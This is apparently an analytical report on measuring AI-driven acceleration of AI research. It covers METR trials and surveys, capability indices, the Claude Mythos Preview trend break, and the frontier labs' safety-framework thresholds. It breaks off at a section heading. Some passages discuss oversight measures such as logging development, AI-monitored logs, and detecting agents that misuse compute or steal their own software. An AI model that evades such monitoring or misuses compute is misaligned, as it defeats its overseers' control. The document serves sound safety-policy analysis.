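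METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem because developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Timing became unreliable too, because developers would work on something else while an agent was running. For example, a developer might run three agents at once and finish three tasks in four hours, when each would have taken three hours by hand. If the developer records four hours for each task, AI appears to slow the work down, even though it more than doubled the output.

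METR thinks its raw figures are probably a lower bound. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the idea that AI helps some tasks much more than others, though the differences it finds are modest. It estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The reanalysis can't account for the tasks and people missing from the trial.

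In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR tried to solve the problem by letting every participant use AI. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

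This design removes the main reason to refuse, and participants can't avoid the tasks that AI would speed up most. But it only compares one model with another. METR could build a longer comparison by multiplying the results of successive trials, so two improvements of 1.8 times would make people 3.2 times as fast, but only on the task tested. Making a program run faster is also close to ideal for AI, because a computer can measure every attempt, so the gain for research as a whole is probably smaller. And because the trials measure active human time, they leave out much of the waiting for chips that limits real research.

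### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys are cheap and can cover the parts of research that trials leave out, but their answers vary widely. Kwa reports that in an Anthropic survey from March 2026, the median respondent estimated that their own output had increased by a factor of 4. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at a factor of 1.4 to 2.

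Anthropic's staff may well get more out of AI than other people do, since they use the newest models early. But a factor of 4 is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Under the formula Kwa borrowed, a labour multiplier of 4 would slightly more than double that pace. Either the staff overestimated AI's effect on their work, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or the formula gives too much weight to labour.

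Speed and value also differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do, which METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* explains with ideas from the economics of price indexes. Suppose a researcher works 36 hours a week on experiments and 4 hours on charts, and AI makes charts 20 times as fast to produce but doesn't help with experiments. The old week's work now takes 36.2 hours instead of 40, so AI makes the researcher 1.1 times as fast at the old tasks. If the researcher still spends 4 hours on charts but makes 20 times as many, the new week's work would have taken 116 hours by hand, so AI makes the researcher 2.9 times as fast at the new tasks. The increase in value is somewhere between these two figures, because the extra charts are worth something but nobody would have spent 76 hours making them by hand.

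The relevant figure for a labour multiplier is the increase in value, even if a respondent who claims to be three times as fast is giving an honest and accurate answer about the new tasks.

The same problem affects attempts to replace people's impressions with records of their work. Epoch AI looked at the code changes developers added to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. By this measure, a small but growing share of the developers' days contained more than 24 hours of work. Nobody could do that by hand, so AI must have helped a great deal. But the developers would not have made all of these changes without AI. METR's Amy Deng, who developed the method on 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, used it to estimate only an upper bound on the gain.

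Survey questions can at least be more specific. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of task separately, such as how many hours a week AI saves on debugging or on reviewing AI-written code. Comparing teams could also show whether AI helps safety researchers less than it helps the people who train more powerful models. This comparison could still be valid even if both teams greatly exaggerate the time saved, provided they exaggerate about equally.

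### Records that companies could keep

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together because each can be misleading. This section describes five in detail because they cover different aspects of a company's research.

Data on how researchers spend their time would come from software that monitors their screens and uses AI to classify what is on them. The company would report how much time researchers spend writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI, checking its output and so on. A large shift towards instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. The software can't record somebody thinking about a problem on a walk, or show whether an hour of checking was harder than an hour of coding. Staff might also reasonably object to being monitored.

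Compute use offers a check that doesn't require observing people. If AI is taking over research, a company should be using a growing share of its chips to run AI for its own staff. Comparing this with the chips that serve customers helps separate automation from ordinary growth. More efficient models can make this measure misleading, because the same work then needs fewer chips.

The third metric is compute's share of all research spending, which accountants could easily calculate. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on compute, the share is 80%. The share rises as AI replaces paid labour, but it would also rise to 90% if the company spent $9 billion on compute to train a bigger model. It is nearly useless as a measure of automation unless we know what the compute is for.

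Recording AI's role in high-stakes decisions would come closer to measuring its contribution to judgement, which most other measurements miss. Whenever a company approved a large training run, divided compute between teams or released a model, the people responsible would note on a short form whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. Some might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and companies would be reluctant to share the answers, which reveal strategy.

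Finally, a company could take random samples of AI-written code and analysis and record who reviewed them, which faults they found and how long it took to find them. More faults with the same amount of review would mean that the AI's work needed closer oversight. Fewer faults could mean either that the AI had improved or that people had stopped noticing its mistakes. This metric does not measure speed, but it could help a company notice that its staff were losing the ability to catch errors.

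Chan and colleagues also warn that the metrics could show a lot of automation while one remaining human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limited progress. If AI then took over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically while most of the metrics hardly changed.

Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this, since companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation. When METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, it got access to a lot of internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to avoid helping other developers.

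### Why writing 90% of the code does not make research ten times faster

The share of code that AI writes is probably the most quoted sign of automation, and it is easy to misread. A 90% share does not necessarily mean a tenfold speed-up, even though people then write only a tenth of the code. The table shows what that share could mean for one researcher if the total amount of code stays the same and AI helps with nothing else.

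| Activity | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 14 | 1.4 |
| Checking and fixing code | 6 | 10 |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 8 | 8 |
| Analysing results | 7 | 7 |
| Meetings and everything else | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **31.4** |

The researcher does the same work about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding and checking perfectly, the remaining work would take 20 hours, so the speed-up would be twofold. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to cut the whole 40-hour week to four hours.

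The effect on AI progress is smaller still. Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55, which implies that software progresses 1.14 times as fast. If software accounts for two-fifths of all progress, AI overall improves about 6% faster. These estimates are deliberately low because they leave out AI's help with other parts of research, but they are compatible with AI writing 90% of the code.

The total amount of code doesn't stay the same either. If people write 1,000 lines, as they always did, and AI adds 9,000 lines of dashboards and experiments that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is also 90%, but the people have saved no time. AI may also use more lines for the same job. Kwa finds that ten developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by a middling value of 1.83 gives 4.4. In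 the version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with the most important code, the labour multiplier is then about 2.

It would be more useful to know how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's September 2026 figures are an attempt to measure this share, which they put at 1% in March and 26% in August. If the 26% is a share of the work that people would otherwise have done, and supervising the AI takes no time, researchers could get through all their work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real labour multiplier could be higher, because AI also helps with much of the other 74%, or lower, if the 26% includes a lot of work that nobody would have done by hand.

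The growth is more alarming than the level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the March and August figures alone reaches 100% in late 2027, whereas an S-shaped curve, which often fits the spread of a new technology, passes 90% in January. Both dates would be too early if the work that AI has not yet taken over is the hardest to automate, which seems likely because models still do badly on tasks that need judgement.

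## Measuring the speed-up from the pace of AI progress

If AI is making research much faster, the rate of improvement from one model to the next should start to rise. An analyst can track how good each new model is, look for a point where the trend gets steeper, and then ask whether AI caused the change. Unlike timing researchers, this method doesn't require converting hours saved into a speed-up, but it does require scoring all the models on one scale, even if they were never given the same tests.

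### How a capability index works

A capability index merges many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method that psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best fit all the known results. Harder benchmarks can be added to the index as models master the old ones, so it stays informative when a single benchmark no longer is.

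The size of a point is arbitrary. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 (range 152 to 158) and the original GPT-4 a score of 126 (range 115 to 133).

Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, the company fits one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to the scores of its best models after it. The slope ratio is the second slope divided by the first, so it is 2 if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30.

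### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored so well that the company tested for a break in the trend, and the result depended heavily on where it put the break.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
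| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one release, or about ten weeks, more than doubles the ratio. With the later break, the second line is based on little data besides Mythos Preview.

A safer measure is how far the model stood above the old trend line. In a slightly different calculation, Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to eight models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, which is 0.43 years of progress (5.8/13.6), so it came roughly five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

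A model can come five months early without progress having become any faster. Suppose Mythos Preview was a one-off jump of 5.8 points, after which the index went back to rising by 13.6 points a year. Somebody comparing the old trend with the average pace since just before the jump would get these ratios:

| Time since the jump | Points gained | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.1 | 3.6 |
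| 6 months | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 33.0 | 1.2 |

A company that measured soon after one unusually good model would report an alarming figure, which would then fall on its own. Waiting a year would make the figure much more reliable, but could use up the time the threshold was meant to provide.

Opus 4.7's score doesn't show whether this was a one-off jump. It was lower than Mythos Preview's, so Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier and the slope ratio excludes it. Its ordinary score is also only weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. The two models were announced so close together that Mythos Preview had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

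Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, were responsible for the gains whose causes it could identify. The researchers involved said in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to publish, because the details would help competitors, though it shared some of them with outside reviewers.

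Outside analysts were also cautious, though for different reasons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos Preview was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat, could explain the jump. Greenblatt also suspected larger or better pretraining and guessed that the model took about 10^27 operations to train. But that is roughly on the industry's long-run compute trend, so it explains an unusual jump only if Anthropic had previously been below the trend. The guess may also be too high, since Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute usually are.

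### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

One company releases too few frontier models for a very convincing test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used models from across the industry and four measures of capability. For each measure, it compared eight possible curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To guard against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts poorly, it fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

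Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

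The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models to work under these limits, whereas the other three measures mostly consist of programming and mathematics, which developers had worked hard to improve. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

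An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the capability index in April 2024, after which scores rose 90% faster. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Anthropic put AI's share of its research at 1% as late as March 2026, so AI can hardly have been doing much of the work in 2024. An alarm for AI-driven speed-up, set to go off when progress nearly doubled, would have gone off that year because people had learned to train reasoning models.

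### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November 2026, much better evidence of a further acceleration at Anthropic was available. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it.

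On Anthropic's index, the slope ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would be a good reason to distrust the ratio of 1.9.

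Including recent internal models also raises the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that somebody looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Outsiders may see an acceleration later than the company does because they see the models later.

The doubling applies to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) mention METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers also cannot check how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, because Anthropic redacted some of the material. Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that AI progress has accelerated at a company whose AI does a substantial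 share of the research.

### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

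Both companies could be right, since they use different indices and Anthropic may have automated more of its research. The situation at DeepMind may also have changed quickly, or its leaders may disagree about it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of those leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November.

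A steady index also doesn't prove that AI is contributing nothing, since AI may only be making up for new ideas getting harder to find. So looking for a break can miss a contribution from AI, as well as credit AI with a contribution that people made.

### Finding the cause of a break

Suppose, as Greenblatt did, that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress and compute for the rest. If AI doubles the speed of software progress, AI as a whole improves 2/5 × 2 + 3/5 = 1.4 times as fast. If a company instead doubles the rate at which its training compute grows, AI improves 2/5 + 3/5 × 2 = 1.6 times as fast, with no help from AI. The index rises in both cases, so a rise alone doesn't show whether AI caused the speed-up.

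A company can check compute and staff because it has records of both. METR used Anthropic's records to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident in this finding. New methods are much harder to account for. A better training method raises the index by the same amount whether a person or an AI thought of it, and often a person will have had the idea while an AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and found the bug.

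A new method can also speed up progress only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand as fast.

That slowdown had not happened by November, when METR's latest figure still amounted to roughly tenfold growth a year. But the reasoning in *METR Time Horizons* is sound, because a company can expand a new method from almost nothing only once.

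The index also lags, since work that AI does today may show up in it only when the next model finishes training, several months later. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview therefore concerned help from older, weaker models, and provides little evidence about what Mythos Preview itself later contributed.

METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by the autumn. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2. The progress multiplier would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is well below 2 even though the pace has doubled.

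This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in April. The company estimated that to double the pace of progress, AI would have to multiply its staff's productivity by about 40, roughly ten times the factor of 4 suggested by their survey answers. Redwood Research thought a factor of 4 would nearly be enough. In the simple formula that Kwa used, Anthropic's estimate gives labour a weight of only 0.19, compared with Kwa's 0.55. With Anthropic's weight, a progress multiplier of 1.7 would require a labour multiplier of about 15, compared with only 2.5 with Kwa's. The most likely explanation seems to be that Anthropic's April estimate was too pessimistic about how much extra labour helps, though AI may have become vastly more useful in half a year, or METR's 80% may be too high.

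### Whether "twice as fast" has a fixed meaning

Even if analysts knew exactly what caused AI progress, they would still have trouble measuring its pace. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued that no existing score measures AI capability in units of equal size. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50% better. Similarly, benchmarks can usually rank models, but to say that progress has doubled, an analyst must also know that a ten-point gain this year is as big as a ten-point gain three years ago.

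In a capability index, the size of the gaps between models comes from the formula. The formula assumes that going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, and that this holds for every benchmark in the index. The data do not establish either assumption. Lewis accepts that using a similar formula would change only the details. But if each benchmark could have its own curve, the results would give little more than the order of the models.

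Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was also an advance of 1.3 doublings, which is impressive but not absurd. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the figures alone which scale is right. Lewis has the same objection to pretraining loss, which can be measured exactly but has no simple relation to a model's capability.

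He also suspects that part of the 2024 acceleration came from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and other work that suits reasoning models, and they separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. METR's suite similarly combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepened roughly where models moved from one set to the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't join different test sets in this way, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and Epoch AI's explanation fits the WeirdML result equally well. But it means that three measures speeding up together are weaker evidence than they appear, since all three could share the same fault.

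Lewis is right that "1.9 times as fast" is less exact than it sounds, but a break in the trend still matters. When an index has risen in a nearly straight line for years and then starts rising faster, either the models or the tests have changed, and it is worth finding out which.

### Wordings that survive these problems

The progress multiplier does not depend on the scale used to measure progress. If a company would need twelve months to build its next model without AI's help and needs six with it, the multiplier is two on any scale, because both cases start and end at the same level of capability. The scale matters only when analysts estimate the multiplier by comparing this year's progress with an earlier year's, because models were then improving over a different range of capability.

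Effective compute, which is how much compute the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model, partly solves this problem. A doubling of effective compute has a fixed meaning, at least while the old methods could still have produced such a model with enough compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. But the study defined how good the models were by having an imaginary panel of experts judge their relative economic value, so the measure still depends on arbitrary choices, now in the panel's judgements.

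*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes another wording, used in Anthropic's policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. The table compares this wording with the alternatives.

| Wording | If people or extra chips caused the break | If points on the index are unequal |
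|---|---|---|
| The index rises twice as fast as before | False alarm | The result depends on the index |
| Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Works if the assessor can see the company's records | The result depends on the index |
| Effective compute grows three times as fast | False alarm | Holds up better, but somebody must judge the models |
| AI halves the time needed to build the next model | No false alarm | Unaffected, but nobody can observe it directly |

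Anthropic's wording accounts for the cause of a speed-up better than a threshold that only requires a doubling. Its baseline, the "fastest sustained rate", is also sensible because it prevents a company from comparing itself with an unusually slow period. The policy would be stronger if it also specified the version of the index, the models to include and the method for deciding where the trend breaks, since those choices moved METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

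Whether the cause of a speed-up should matter depends on the danger. If the worry is that laws and safety testing can't keep up, a doubling in the pace of progress leaves just as little time whether it comes from new data centres or from AI, so the "false alarm" in the first row would not be false. The cause does matter for the feedback loop and the loss of human understanding, because both require AI to be doing the research. A policy could reasonably have one threshold for the pace of progress, whatever drives it, and another for AI's share of the work.

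The rule also has to specify what happens when the estimate is too rough to settle whether the threshold has been met. If the best estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a rule that applies when the best estimate reaches 2 does not yet require anything, but a rule that applies unless the company can show that the speed-up is below 2 already takes effect.

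## Where developers draw the line and how they judge a crossing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for AI research in their safety frameworks. Nobody can measure exactly how much a model speeds up that research, so the verdict on whether it has crossed a threshold depends heavily on how the company words the threshold and who makes the decision.

### The companies' thresholds

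Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version in early December, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", the AI-driven doubling of the earlier pace of progress that Cotra described. The earlier pace must have lasted at least three model generations, the new pace must also be double what Anthropic would have expected, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

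Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year extra compute and better algorithms each make training three times as effective, so together they make it 9 times as effective. A year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen (its wording is "observe or expect"), so the company can declare the threshold met before the pace has doubled.

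Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious activity, and test alignment systematically. It also wants its own staff to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor a developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it says it cannot commit to this alone. It makes a firmer promise for when it has a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead.

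The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings below date from 2025, and either company may have revised them since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the "high" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "critical" level means fully automated research, shown either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by much faster progress. To meet the second test, a model would have to bring about an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. OpenAI requires strong security at the high level and would halt development at the critical level until it had worked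 out adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. AI reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second, which calls for stricter security, when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework doesn't define "substantially" with a number, although its first version, from May 2024, gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example. "Any team" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the team whose work is easiest to automate or every team in the company.

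### Two proposals from outside the companies

Davidson gives a number for the dangerous level, and explains it, in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He calls AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. He treats the doubling he had proposed in 2023 as a warning that this level is near.

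Davidson gives three reasons for setting the threshold at a tripled pace of progress. An AI that tripled the pace would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks. If better algorithms previously halved the compute needed for training each year, a tripled pace would cut it to an eighth each year, which he compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without any extra training compute. And the pace might rise well beyond triple soon afterwards. All three reasons would support a threshold of 2.5 or 4 times almost as well. Davidson presents the proposal as a rough research note, which seems appropriately tentative.

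The details of the warning sign are more useful than the exact number. Davidson measures the doubling in pace over 18 months so that a short run of luck doesn't trigger the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The shorter period matters because a company whose pace suddenly doubled and then stayed there would take the full 18 months to meet the longer version. His test for sudden jumps might consist of ten research tasks. The test would have to be easy enough that an AI that failed it could not plausibly triple the pace, but it would not have to measure the speed-up.

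*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents misusing its compute.

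Clymer and colleagues call this the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", but the threshold is much lower than that description suggests. If a workforce 100 times as large is worth only a tenfold speed-up, as in AI Futures Project's model, losing half the staff is like slowing everyone down by a factor of 1.4. A company would then cross the threshold at a labour multiplier of about 1.4, or lower if it laid off its least productive half.

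The second threshold concerns AI agents that could quickly bring about catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. Capabilities are catastrophic if they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. The paper calls this "little compute", but the limit is surprisingly loose. By the time such agents exist, companies should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and be able to protect their software from well-resourced thieves, including their own AI.

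Clymer and colleagues based the numbers in both thresholds on a group's agreement rather than an estimate of risk. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". That makes the loose definitions easier to forgive, but it also means nothing has to happen when a company crosses a threshold. Their most practical claim is that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so companies need to start long before they reach either threshold.

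### The thresholds on one scale

The table converts the numerical thresholds into the speed of software progress and of overall AI progress. Bold figures come directly from the thresholds. The others assume that compute keeps growing at its usual rate and that, as in Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. The first two rows also use Kwa's formula and treat giving every researcher an assistant as doubling the workforce.

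| Threshold | Baseline | Software progress | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Same company without AI agents | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| OpenAI, high | 2024 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Davidson, warning sign | 2020–2023 | **2×** | 1.5× |
| Davidson, dangerous level | 2020–2023 | **3×** | 2× |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help | 3× | **2×** |
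| OpenAI, critical | 2024 | 9× | **5×** |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Historical rates | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic's doubling and Davidson's tripling are about the same speed-up, because Anthropic counts all progress and Davidson counts only software. But Davidson wanted companies to pause at his warning sign unless they already had strong protections. Anthropic's threshold is therefore roughly where he thought the serious danger would begin.

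OpenAI's critical level is far higher and triggers the strictest response, a halt. But a company that had kept up the required pace for several months would already have made years of progress. Anthropic, with a labour multiplier of perhaps 2 or more, has almost certainly passed the equivalent of the two lowest thresholds.

These conversions are rough. If software accounts for two-fifths of progress, as Greenblatt assumed, software would have to improve 3.5 times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold and 11 times as fast to reach OpenAI's critical level.

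The baselines also differ, which can matter as much as the multiples. Growth in Epoch AI's capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024. If software progress sped up by the same amount, twice the 2020–2023 pace would be only slightly faster than the industry's pace in late 2024, while twice the late-2024 pace would be 3.8 times the 2020–2023 pace.

The thresholds about replacing researchers don't belong on this scale, because they describe what AI could do rather than how fast research is going. A new model could meet one of them the day its training ends, months before any measure of progress changed. Another model might double the pace of research but meet none of them, because it would still need people to choose every research direction.

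### The February 2026 verdict

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses, among other dangers, whether its models have crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company reached this conclusion.

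Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish someone who put the chance at 1% from someone who put it at 49%.

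Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

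The company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results. Employees also learned from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model needed the next tier of safeguards, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that anyone had come under strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, because developers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

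METR saw a lot of information that the public did not, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration. Anthropic also shared details of how staff used the model, scores on its capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR said this gave meaningful extra evidence that the risk was low, but not enough to show it was very low.

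| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant problems | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant problems | Yes |

METR's uncertainty about the second claim matters most for a threshold based on research speed. Progress could speed up enormously if AI took over the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the overall direction. Showing that a model cannot replace a junior researcher does not rule out such a speedup. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that automation would become dangerous sooner in AI research than in other fields.

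METR agreed with the final verdict mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, so the published case for the verdict was weak even though the verdict was most likely right.

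In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as it stood in late April. The second accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and omits the complaint about the employee who never answered. Neither covers the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The February verdict no longer applied to Anthropic's most capable model by the time readers could see an outside opinion on that verdict.

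### What changed in August and November

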